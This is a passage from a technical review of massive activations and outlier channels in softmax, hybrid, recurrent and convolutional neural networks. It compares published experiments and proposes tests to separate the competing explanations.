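The models in Dong and colleagues' study are less closely matched. Qwen3-1.7B has about 30% more parameters than GLA-1.3B, and it normalizes its queries and keys, which the researchers credit with suppressing outliers. Qwen2.5 lacks this normalization and has much higher kurtosis than Qwen3, so part of the large gap between GLA and Qwen2.5 reflects a difference between two generations of softmax models. The researchers say their conclusions are based largely on correlations.

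The models also differed in their learned normalization weights, which were generally below 1 in GLA and above 1 in Qwen3. Normalization therefore amplified activations more in the softmax model. But Qwen3-Next, a hybrid, also has weights below 1, which Dong and colleagues attribute to weight decay on those weights. A training choice can thus produce the same pattern as using a different type of attention.

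### Rescaling and noise suppression

Qiu, Huang and colleagues' results fit the first two predictions of the noise-suppression hypothesis, but they would fit any other reason for rescaling equally well, and at least two others are plausible.

Outliers may affect training stability through RMSNorm, whose divisor also divides the gradients that pass back through the layer. An outlier that shrinks the other channels to 0.3 of their size therefore shrinks their gradients by the same factor. This could explain why clipping outliers harms training, and why the model with DynamicTanh had trouble at a high learning rate.

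The other is that a steady outlier can preserve information that RMSNorm would normally remove. Suppose the ordinary channels have a typical size of 1 at one token and 2 at another. RMSNorm alone brings both to 1. With a constant outlier of 510 among 2,048 channels, the divisor is about 11.3 for the first token and 11.4 for the second, so the sizes become 0.09 and 0.17, and the second token's ordinary channels remain almost twice as large. Residual sinks are large at nearly every token, so they could work this way. To suppress noise, they would instead have to grow at tokens with more interference, and neither study measured whether they do.

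Dong and colleagues estimated superposition from the overlap between the vectors in the output matrix, which has one vector for each word in the vocabulary. GLA had less overlap than Qwen3 and lighter tails, which agrees with the third prediction, that more interference goes with larger outliers. But the researchers didn't vary the overlap independently of the architecture, and they measured it only for output vectors, not for the features that earlier layers use.

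An outlier channel in the output weights could also be a cause of the measured overlap, raising it without the model storing any more features. If every output vector has unit length and a component of 0.3 in one shared channel, that channel alone adds 0.09 to the overlap of every pair. Random directions in 2,048 channels typically overlap by only about 0.02.

Training in 4 bits instead of 16 also reduced both the overlap and the largest activations. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of superposition either, because a 4-bit format cuts off or rounds away values regardless of superposition.

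The version of GatedNorm with one gate per token allows a more direct test. Its gate value measures how much the model shrinks each token's vector, so researchers don't have to infer this from an outlier. They could train such a model on artificial data with known features and vary how many are active at once. If rescaling suppresses noise, the gate should close further when more features are active, by more than RMSNorm's own adjustment can explain.

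## Hybrid models: large activations just before attention layers

In a hybrid model, layers with and without softmax attention share one residual stream, one training run and one optimizer. Comparing layers within a hybrid avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between whole models. Researchers can also move the softmax layers and check whether the massive activations move with them. If the do-nothing argument is right, they should, because only the softmax layers need a sink. Noise suppression, word frequency and the Adam optimizer would not explain why large values appear near softmax layers in particular.

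Su and colleagues found that massive activations in hybrid models build up at the sink token just before each softmax attention layer. When these layers are far apart, the activations mostly disappear in between.

### Where the peaks occur

The study used public 24-layer models with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, built on five kinds of linear attention: RetNet, HGRN, GLA, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. These differ mainly in how they discard old information. For example, RetNet's state decays at a fixed rate, while GLA computes the rate from the input. Models of the same size had the same training data and settings, but the number of layers using softmax attention ranged from 0 to 24.

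Su and colleagues followed one token per text through the layers, because the token with the largest activation in a hybrid often changes from one layer to the next, and a record of the maximum would mix several tokens. They chose the token that received the most attention from later tokens, averaged over all softmax layers and heads. This was usually the first token. After every layer, they recorded its largest activation magnitude in any channel.

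In the models with two softmax layers (a ratio of 12:1), 11 linear-attention layers precede each softmax layer. Su and colleagues counted how often the sink token's value peaked in the last of these 11. Over 500 texts, this happened 99.4% to 100% of the time in all ten models, compared with 9.1% for a layer picked at random.

This rate overstates how distinctive the peaks are. Ordinary tokens also had their highest value in that layer 41 to 94% of the time, perhaps because activations tend to grow with depth. The height of the peak better distinguishes the sink token from ordinary tokens. At the sink token, the value in the last layer was on average 1.9 to 28 times the highest earlier value, but at ordinary tokens it was at most 1.5 times.

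The 500 texts also amount to fewer than 500 independent tests. The first token can attend only to itself, so its activations are identical in all texts that open with the same start marker. Su and colleagues report this repetition in two of the Gated DeltaNet models. The agreement between five designs at two sizes is stronger evidence than the number of texts.

### From peaks to a plateau

With more softmax layers, the activation no longer disappears between peaks. To measure this, Su and colleagues divided the sink token's value at each layer between two peaks by the smaller peak, capped each ratio at 100%, and averaged the ratios. The table gives this retention for the 1.3-billion-parameter models, with the average size of the activation between peaks in parentheses.

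| Linear attention | 2 softmax layers | 4 softmax layers | 8 softmax layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 18.8% (25) | 60.0% (103) | 85.4% (237) |
| HGRN | 7.2% (15) | 40.2% (133) | 92.5% (369) |
| GLA | 27.3% (38) | 51.7% (71) | 88.0% (361) |
| DeltaNet | 23.1% (42) | 44.6% (85) | 84.4% (406) |
| Gated DeltaNet | 18.4% (33) | 26.6% (34) | 77.8% (304) |

When all 24 layers use softmax, the plateau covers most of the network, as in an ordinary transformer.

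The shorter distance between softmax layers does not by itself explain the plateau. In a hybrid with two softmax layers that Su and colleagues traced in detail, the softmax layer itself removed most of the large value. If every softmax layer did this, retention would be low no matter how soon the next one came. Models with more softmax layers must therefore cancel the value later. They may do so simply because a value left in the residual stream does not have to be recreated for the next softmax layer. Su and colleagues leave open what determines the timing.

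### Moving the softmax layer

The placement experiment is the most direct test of whether softmax layers cause the peaks. Su and colleagues trained three 340-million-parameter Gated DeltaNet models from scratch on 10 billion tokens. Each model had one softmax layer among its 24 layers, and the models differed only in that layer's position.

| Position of the softmax layer | Peak just before it | Perplexity | Accuracy in finding facts in documents |
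|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | Weak | 14.00 | 8.0% |
| Layer 12 | Pronounced | 13.78 | 60.4% |
| Layer 20 | Largest | 13.84 | 53.7% |

The peak moved with the softmax layer, so it isn't tied to a particular depth. In the model with softmax at layer 12, the peak was already visible after a billion training tokens.

The do-nothing argument does not explain why the peak before layer 4 was weak. Ordinary activations may be smaller early in the network, so a smaller value would be enough to dominate the token's normalized vector. Or the model may make little use of such an early softmax layer, which would fit its poor score on finding facts.

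Gates on the softmax layers made the peaks much smaller, but a weak one still formed in the same place. Limiting the multiplication in the feed-forward layers had much less effect. In a separate pair of models with six softmax layers each, Su and colleagues capped the two factors in each gated feed-forward unit at 4 and 25, so no product could exceed 100. The first token's peak fell only from 261 to 241. A layer can still produce a large value by adding up many units, so peaks of this size don't require extreme products. The cap also lowered the average score on ten tasks from 49.4% to 44.8%.

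### Following one value through the network

The largest value at a token can switch channels between layers, so a rise and fall in the maximum could involve two unrelated values. To rule this out, Su and colleagues followed a single channel of the sink token in a 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet hybrid with softmax at layers 12 and 24:

1. Layer 11, which uses linear attention, adds an extreme value to the channel.
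2. In layer 12, later tokens give the sink token a disproportionate share of their softmax attention.
3. Layer 12 adds a value of the opposite sign, which cancels most of the extreme value.

This sequence closely fits the do-nothing argument, since the network produces the value just before a softmax layer can use it and removes it soon afterwards. It fits less well with Sun and colleagues' proposal that massive activations act as constants for the whole network, because most layers of this hybrid run without the value.

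Plateaus also tend to stay in the same few channels. In the 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet model with eight softmax layers, the sink token's largest value was in the same channel for 87% of adjacent layer pairs. In 90% of cases, the channel with the largest value at one softmax layer was among the top four at the next.

### Hybrids in public use

Su and colleagues then examined 12 public models from four families. Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 combine softmax attention with linear attention, while Nemotron-H and Zamba2 combine softmax attention with Mamba-2. For seven of the models, the table compares the sink token with an ordinary token near the ninth position. "Aligned" is the share of softmax layers with the highest value directly before them.

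| Model | Aligned, sink token | Aligned, ordinary token | Sink token's peak relative to its highest earlier value | Average size between peaks, sink and ordinary token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear 48B, base | 100% | 96% | 3.3 times | 38 and 22 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, base | 92% | 86% | 2.3 times | 20 and 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99% | 68% | 2.0 times | 24 and 5.7 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 75% | 84% | 6.1 times | 245 and 21 |
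| Nemotron-H-47B | 100% | 84% | 1.2 times | 413 and 78 |
| Nemotron-H-56B | 98% | 90% | 2.1 times | 343 and 131 |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 100% | 91% | 4.0 times | 98 and 17 |

The pattern is less consistent here than in the small research models. In Nemotron-H-8B, the sink token's peak was out of place at one of the four softmax layers in every text, so its peaks were less well aligned than the ordinary token's. In Nemotron-H-47B, the peak was only 1.2 times the highest earlier value, a ratio no higher than the ordinary token's. In one Zamba2 model, the difference was less than 1%. The sink token's values are large throughout these last two models, so peaks hardly stand out.

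Between peaks, the sink token had larger values than the ordinary tokens in all 12 models. Mamba-based networks can therefore have massive activations at sink tokens, at least when they also contain softmax layers.

The do-nothing argument does not explain large values at ordinary tokens, such as the average of 131 in Nemotron-H-56B. These values might come from outlier channels, but the study records only the largest value at each layer, so it can't show whether the same channel is large at most tokens.

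### Peak sizes in hybrids and softmax models

The survey of maximum activations by Chen, Tian and colleagues includes one hybrid family, Qwen3.5. Its peaks are far below those of the older Qwen3, which uses softmax in every layer:

| Type of model | Qwen3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, about 30 billion parameters | 35,328 | About 1,850 |
| Mixture of experts, 30 to 35 billion parameters | 1,512 | 132 |

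Three of the four models that failed the survey's test for massive activations were Qwen3.5 models. Qwen3.5 uses linear attention in some layers, but it also gates its softmax layers, and gating alone can reduce the largest activations by as much as they fell from the earlier generation to Qwen3.5. The two generations may also have been trained differently, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the drop comes from linear attention.

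A much smaller experiment found the opposite order. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained four designs with about a million parameters each, using three random seeds per design. They took the largest activation entering each layer and averaged it over the layers:

| Model | Average of the layers' largest activations |
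|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 74.9 |
| Softmax attention with a gate | 36.2 |
| Hybrid | 97.9 |
| Hybrid that replaces the running sum in the residual stream | 38.9 |

The hybrid with two softmax layers had a larger maximum activation than the model with eight, which suggests that softmax attention alone does not determine the size of the largest activations. This is weak evidence against the do-nothing argument, which concerns extreme values at sink tokens, because Rizwan and colleagues took the maximum over all tokens. The 97.9 could come from an outlier channel instead.

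The hybrid also failed to learn its task of retrieving a value from the text, scoring 6.0%, below the 8.3% expected by chance. Rizwan and colleagues attribute this to their simplified linear attention, which cannot erase old values before it writes new ones. In Qiu, Huang and colleagues' much larger models, the hybrid's peak fell between those of the softmax and linear models.

In the model in the last row of the table, each layer receives a weighted average of earlier outputs instead of their sum, so large values cannot build up from layer to layer. The drop from 97.9 to 38.9 suggests that this build-up contributed to the hybrid's large activations.

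### Models without softmax layers

The public set includes ten pure linear-attention models, one for each design at each size. They should be the most useful comparison for testing whether softmax is necessary. Su and colleagues plot the first token's largest activation in these models but report no magnitudes. The models have no softmax layers, so they cannot have peaks before such layers, but they could still have massive activations elsewhere.

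The study's main measurements cannot settle this because they require softmax layers. The study defines the sink token as the one with the highest average attention over those layers, and a model without them has no softmax weights to average. The alignment and retention scores also use the softmax layers to mark where a peak should occur.

The first token is a reasonable substitute, but measuring only there could miss massive activations at a newline or full stop. Searching every token and channel would avoid this problem and also distinguish massive activations from outlier channels like those in Qiu, Huang and colleagues' pure linear model.

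### Removing the large values

Su and colleagues tested whether hybrids use these activations by removing them from six Gated DeltaNet models. They set the first token's four largest channels to zero at the input to each softmax attention layer. Average accuracy over ten tasks fell from 51.63% to 29.43%.

Retrieval accuracy fell most. In the 340-million-parameter model with eight softmax layers, accuracy on three tests of finding a planted fact fell from 71.8%, 82.6% and 21.4% to zero. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, it fell only from 67.3% to 63.9%. This makes sense because a hybrid relies on its softmax layers for precise recall, and without a working sink, a softmax head must put more weight on tokens that would otherwise get little.

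Deleting fewer channels sometimes did not reduce accuracy. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model with two softmax layers, deleting only the largest channel left average accuracy at 62.6%, compared with 62.5% before, while deleting four lowered it to 25.9%. Apparently, the remaining large channels can serve the same function as the deleted one.

Su and colleagues then ran several controls on the two models with eight softmax layers. The table gives average accuracy on four retrieval tasks.

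| Change to the first token at each softmax layer's input | 340 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 47.1% |
| Four largest channels set to zero | 4.5% | 28.9% |
| The same, with the RMSNorm divisor frozen | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Four random other channels set to zero | 29.3% | 47.1% |
| Four largest channels set to their average over the text's tokens | 21.9% | 21.9% |

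Deleting four random channels did no harm, but those channels held much smaller values. Su and colleagues looked for four other channels of similar total size and found none, so they couldn't separate the effect of deleting the original four from that of deleting a large part of the vector.

The result in the last row doesn't conflict with the test in which Sun and colleagues replaced massive activations in LLaMA2-7B with their averages and saw no damage, because the averages were computed differently. Sun and colleagues averaged over many texts, which kept the values extreme. The average in the last row is over the tokens of one text, most of which have no massive activation, so the replacement is much smaller than the original value.

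### What the frozen divisor shows

Deleting a large activation removes the value itself and also makes the other channels larger after normalization. In the invented layer from the first section, zeroing the 400 at the first token lowers the divisor from 40 to 0.85, so that token's other entries come out 47 times larger.

Su and colleagues separated these effects by keeping the divisor at its old value after the deletion, so the softmax layer received the same numbers as before in all the other channels. If the large activations mattered only because they rescaled the others, accuracy should have returned to normal.

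Freezing the divisor recovered only about 44% of the lost accuracy in the smaller model. In the larger one, it made average accuracy worse, although the effect varied by task. Accuracy fell from 41.4% to 19.5% on one task and rose from 11.7% to 21.1% on another. Rescaling seems to explain part of the damage in the smaller model, but the softmax layers also appear to use the large values directly. This would follow from the do-nothing argument, since an extreme value can make the sink token's key stand out only if the attention layer reads it.

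This is evidence against pure rescaling as an explanation of massive activations, and therefore against noise suppression, which works through rescaling. It is not conclusive, because the researchers froze the divisor only where they made the deletion. Later normalization layers calculated their divisors from a vector without the large values, so rescaling there could still cause some of the remaining damage.

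The experiment also changed only the first token, so it provides little evidence about outlier channels at ordinary tokens. In Qiu, Huang and colleagues' softmax model, tiny normalization weights almost removed such a channel before it reached the next layer. Repeating the frozen-divisor test on that channel at every token would show whether rescaling is its only role.

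## RWKV, LSTMs and convolutional networks

RWKV models, LSTMs and convolutional networks do not use softmax attention, and some also lack vector-wide normalization. Studying them could therefore separate explanations that studying Mamba cannot, but there is little direct evidence. Most published measurements cover weights, recurrent states or the range of a whole tensor rather than single channels of the residual stream. The best evidence comes from close relatives of RWKV, which develop weaker outlier channels than a matched softmax model.

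### What RWKV shares with transformers

RWKV is a family of recurrent language models. Each block has a time-mixing layer, which carries information between tokens, and a channel-mixing layer, which serves as the feed-forward block.

The early version RWKV-4 is closer to softmax attention than its recurrent form suggests. In the formula that *RWKVQuant* (2025) gives, the time-mixing layer computes for each channel

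sigmoid(r) × (sum of weight × v over all tokens so far) ÷ (sum of the weights)

where v is a token's value and r depends on the current token. An earlier token's weight is e^(k − distance × w), with a key k and a learned decay rate w. The weights are positive and, after the division, sum to one. The first step of the do-nothing argument therefore applies to RWKV-4. But the sigmoid gate gives the layer a direct way to output almost nothing, since r = −4.6 already cuts the output to 1%. RWKV-4 has no need for a sink.

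RWKV-7 meets the conditions that nearly every other explanation gives for outlier channels. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) describes a model that applies LayerNorm before each layer and adds the layer's output to a residual stream. The 1.5-billion-parameter version has 2,048 channels for a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. The model's channel-mixing layer squares the output of a ReLU, which amplifies large values much as SwiGLU does.

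RWKV-7's training settings should also make it prone to outliers. He et al. found that a larger ε reduces outliers, and RWKV-7's developers used AdamW, a variant of Adam, with ε = 10⁻¹⁸ instead of the usual 10⁻⁸. For a weight with a steady gradient of 10⁻⁹, the usual ε shrinks Adam's step to 9% of full size, while 10⁻¹⁸ leaves it at full size. No published study appears to have counted outlier channels in RWKV-7's residual stream.

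If RWKV has outlier channels, the outliers' alignment with single channels would be less puzzling than in a transformer. RWKV mixes each token's normalized vector with the previous token's before applying any matrix, and each channel has its own mixing weight. The architecture therefore treats channels separately, regardless of the optimizer.

### Large values in RWKV's weights and state

*RWKVQuant* quantizes only the weights. About 60% of the layers in RWKV models suited rounding to evenly spaced levels, compared with about 10% in LLaMA, because RWKV's weights are spread more evenly. The paper describes RWKV's activations as roughly normally distributed, with a few outliers, which it clips when averaging over sample texts. If that held for each token's vector, kurtosis would be near 3 and there would be no strong outlier channels. But the paper does not report kurtosis or whether the outliers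 recur in the same channels.

The RWKV-7 paper examines the recurrent state instead. It compares the 1.5-billion-parameter versions of RWKV-5, RWKV-6 and RWKV-7 on ten book texts of at least 8,192 tokens. The states of the two older models contained values in the thousands. In RWKV-7, the values stayed around 1 and did not grow with the length of the text.

Accumulation alone can produce values of that size. If a state entry keeps a share α of its old value and adds 1 at every token, it settles at 1/(1 − α), which is 1,000 for α = 0.999. The experimental RWKV-6c multiplies each addition by 1 − α, so the same entry would settle at 1. RWKV-7 does not enforce such a limit, but it removes part of the old value stored under the current key before it writes the new one.

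A large state value need not produce an outlier in the residual stream. RWKV-7 normalizes what each head reads from its state. With 64 channels per head, no normalized value can exceed about 8 before the learned weights are applied, however large the state is. The comparison of RWKV versions is therefore evidence about numerical stability inside the layer, but it does not measure the residual stream.

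### Recurrences with and without forgetting

In *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026) trained eleven models that differed only in token mixing, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. All of them, including the softmax models, had gated outputs, so this comparison avoids a complication in Qiu, Huang and colleagues'. None of the models was an RWKV, but the one in the last row of the table comes close to RWKV-7, because both have a separate decay rate for each key channel and partly erase the old value under the current key.

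The table shows how much perplexity rose after each change. "Dominant channel" means the largest channel in the input to the token-mixing layers.

| Token mixing | 4-bit weights and activations | The same, with the residual stream rotated | Dominant channel set to zero | Dominant channel set to its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 98% | 37% | 2,765% | 7.9% |
| Linear attention, no decay | 111% | 48% | 32% | 10.5% |
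| One decay rate per head | 57% | 40% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| One decay rate per channel | 45% | 33% | 19% | 2.5% |
| One decay rate per channel, with erasure | 48% | 37% | 9.9% | 1.7% |

The softmax model had one dominant channel of nearly constant size across tokens and layers, while the models with decay had weaker outliers. Across all eleven models, kurtosis in the residual stream correlated closely with the damage from 4-bit rounding. Rotating the residual stream, which spreads large values over many channels, removed most of the difference between the softmax model and the models with decay.

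Linear attention without decay was as hard to quantize as softmax attention, so its outlier channels are probably about as strong, and removing softmax therefore does not weaken them. Models with decay, which lets them forget, were easier to quantize. All the models used the same normalization, vocabulary and training settings, so these cannot explain the differences between them, though they may still be necessary for outliers to form.

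The last two columns show that setting the channel to zero ruined the softmax model, but replacing it with its average over tokens did little harm, so the model uses the channel mainly as a constant. Pierro and Abreu tested only zeroing, so they could not tell whether Mamba does the same. In both experiments, if the channel was zeroed after normalization, lost rescaling cannot explain the damage.

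Most of the damage in the softmax model came through the queries and keys. A constant part shared by every query affects the attention weights because its product with each key differs, whereas a constant part shared by every key cancels in the softmax. In the earlier three-token example, if that product is 5.3 for one token and 0 for the other two, that one token gets 99% of the weight whatever the current token is. An outlier channel could therefore help direct attention to a sink, and softmax attention would then contribute to outlier channels as well as to massive activations. Nazari and colleagues similarly suggest that models with decay need such a channel less because decay already concentrates them on some of the tokens.

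Noise suppression could explain part of the pattern. A recurrent state without decay keeps every past token, and each one interferes when the model reads another. These models have keys with 128 entries, so two random keys overlap by about 0.09. After 2,000 tokens, the interference is typically about 4 times the size of one stored value. With a decay factor of 0.99, it levels off at about 0.6 times that size. Models with less interference have weaker outliers, which fits this explanation. Softmax attention does not fit, because it has the most dominant channel even though it can select a single token sharply. Nazari and colleagues did not measure interference in any of the models.

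### A thesis on RecurrentGemma

The outlier measurements described so far for HGRN, another gated recurrent network, come from the hybrids that Su and colleagues studied. Zani's bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, *Exploring the Behavior of Outlier Channels in Hybrid-LLM Architectures*, mentions HGRN and RWKV but tests a different model, RecurrentGemma-2B, which is also a hybrid, with recurrent blocks and softmax attention over nearby tokens.

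In the thesis, a channel counts as an outlier if its average over tokens lies more than six standard deviations from the mean of all the channels' averages. This definition covers channels with a steady large value but not one that alternates between 50 and −50. In the recurrent blocks, 0.17% of channels were outliers, compared with 0.12% in attention. At the inputs and outputs of whole layers, where the residual stream passes, 0.13% were outliers, or about three of 2,560 channels. Outlier channels were therefore no rarer in the recurrent parts, but all the layers were trained together, so this doesn't show that recurrence alone would produce them.

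Zani then limited the values in outlier channels to a range around each channel's own average, measured in standard deviations:

| Limit | ARC-Easy (school science) | TriviaQA (factual recall) | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 30.9% | 46.4% |
| 6 | 71.0% | 30.1% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 27.3% | 44.8% |
| 3 | 67.3% | 19.2% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 48.3% | 1.5% | 28.9% |

Zani concludes that outlier channels are essential to the model. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that their variation matters, because clipping around the average keeps each channel's steady value. The criterion for selecting channels also appears to have changed with the limit, so the strictest setting clipped many more channels. Without a test on random channels, the drop to 28.9% could reflect the number of channels clipped rather than their importance.

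### LSTMs and ELMo

LSTMs were the standard recurrent networks for language before transformers. None of the outlier studies described so far includes one. An LSTM carries a cell state c from token to token and outputs h:

cₜ = f × cₜ₋₁ + i × g

hₜ = o × tanh(cₜ)

An LSTM's gates f, i and o lie between 0 and 1, and the new content g lies between −1 and 1. The cell state can grow by up to 1 per token, so it could reach 1,000 after 1,000 tokens. The output stays between −1 and 1 because tanh flattens large values. As in RWKV, the state can hold a large value that doesn't show in the layer's output.

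Thresholds of 6 or 100 would therefore never detect an outlier in an LSTM's output, but relative measures would. Suppose one of 512 channels is 0.95 and the others are 0.01 or −0.01, in about equal numbers. The vector's kurtosis is about 457, close to the maximum of 512. The ratio of the largest magnitude to the median, which He and colleagues also use, is 95. Some LSTMs multiply h by a further matrix, and the result has no fixed limit.

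The nearest published finding is about ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. Kawin Ethayarajh reported in 2019 that its vectors share a common direction, so even those of unrelated words tend to point in similar directions. An outlier channel would cause this, but so would a shared direction spread over many channels. The table shows two pairs of token vectors with four channels each.

| | Spread over channels | One large channel |
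|---|---|---|
| First token | (3, 2, 3, 2) | (5, 1, 0, 0) |
| Second token | (2, 3, 2, 3) | (5, −1, 0, 0) |
| Length of each vector | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| He and colleagues' kurtosis | 1.0 | 3.7 |

A rotation turns one pair into the other, so both have the same lengths and the same cosine similarity. Cosine similarity therefore cannot show whether the shared direction lies along a channel. The upper bound on kurtosis that He and colleagues derived from token similarity is 3.7 for both pairs. The right-hand pair reaches it, while the left-hand pair has the lowest possible kurtosis. ELMo's common direction thus allows for outlier channels but doesn't show that there are any. Anyone with a trained ELMo could find out by computing the kurtosis of its vectors before and after a random rotation, as Elhage and colleagues did for a transformer.

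### Why batch normalization matters

Many convolutional networks use batch normalization, which treats each channel x separately:

output = γ × (x − μ) ÷ √(σ² + ε) + β

Here γ and β are learned. When the trained network runs, μ and σ² are fixed for each channel at values estimated from the training images, so a large value in one channel cannot affect the others. The next table shows this for a vector with four channels, assuming batch normalization has stored a mean of 0 for every channel and a standard deviation of 1 for the first three and 20 for the fourth.

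| Input | After RMSNorm | After batch normalization |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 1, 0.05) |
| (1, −1, 1, 20) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 2.0) | (1, −1, 1, 1) |

During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch of images. An extreme value can therefore shrink other values in its channel, both elsewhere in the same image and in other images, but not values in other channels. The spikes in StyleGAN's generator had a similar effect within a single feature map.

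Batch-normalized classifiers are therefore a useful contrast. ResNet-18 probably stores features in superposition, but an outlier channel could not suppress interference through normalization in this network. If such networks had strong outlier channels, normalization-based noise suppression would not be the only cause of outliers. Finding no outlier channels would be less informative, because developers often train these networks with SGD, and the Adam explanation also predicts few outliers under SGD.

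### Unequal channels in convolutional networks

Channels in batch-normalized networks can have weights of very different sizes. *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (Nagel et al., 2019) describes this in MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, and *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) explains that batch normalization adds to the differences. To save computation, engineers fold the normalization into the preceding layer by multiplying each channel's weights by γ/√(σ² + ε). If two channels have weights of up to 0.5 and γ = 1, but standard deviations of 0.01 and 1, the folded weights reach 50 and 0.5. An 8-bit grid covering −50 to 50 has steps of 0.39, so rounding removes nearly all detail in the second channel.

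The size of a channel between two layers joined by a ReLU is partly arbitrary, so a difference in size between channels may mean little. Multiplying a ReLU's input by any positive s multiplies its output by s. One can therefore divide a channel's incoming weights by s and multiply its outgoing weights by s without changing what the network computes. If the incoming weights reach 50 and the outgoing ones 0.02, s = 50 brings both to 1. In a transformer's residual stream, the same rescaling would change RMSNorm's divisor and therefore every other channel.

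*Analysis of Quantization on MLP-based Vision Models* (2022) reports that ConvMixer, a convolutional network with batch normalization, had an extremely large activation range that made quantization less accurate. ResMLP, an image network without attention, also had an unusually large range. It scales and shifts each channel by learned constants instead of normalizing. In neither model does a large channel shrink the others, so noise suppression through normalization cannot explain either range. Both models also show that extreme values can arise without softmax. But a range depends only on the largest and smallest values in a tensor, so either model might have many moderately large channels, or one extreme value in a single image.

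Replacing ResMLP's scaling with LayerNorm narrowed the range of its activations and made quantization more accurate. He and colleagues found far weaker outliers in transformers without normalization layers, which seems to contradict this, but they measured kurtosis rather than range. LayerNorm limits the absolute size of its output, while kurtosis depends only on how large the channels are relative to each other.

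### ConvNeXt as a test

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with several features borrowed from transformers. According to *Deep Learning-Based Rock Particulate Classification Using Attention-Enhanced ConvNeXt* (2025), it replaces batch normalization with LayerNorm, and ReLU with GELU, a smooth relative. Its LayerNorm rescales all channels at an image position together, so a large value in one channel can shrink the others. ConvNeXt has no softmax attention, and training it on classes of equal size rules out an effect like that of word frequency. None of the work described here reports how large its channel activations are.

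Researchers could train four versions of ConvNeXt and compare them:

| Version | Noise suppression predicts | Adam predicts |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, trained with Adam | Outlier channels | Outlier channels |
| LayerNorm, trained with SGD | A large component, perhaps spread over many channels | Few outlier channels |
| Batch normalization, trained with Adam | No outlier channels | Outlier channels |
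| Batch normalization, trained with SGD | No outlier channels | Few outlier channels |

The two middle rows distinguish between the explanations. A version without normalization layers would be a further control. This is feasible, since He and colleagues cite convolutional networks without these layers that matched the best results on ImageNet. The same recordings would show whether background positions develop unusually high norms, as they do in Vim and VMamba.
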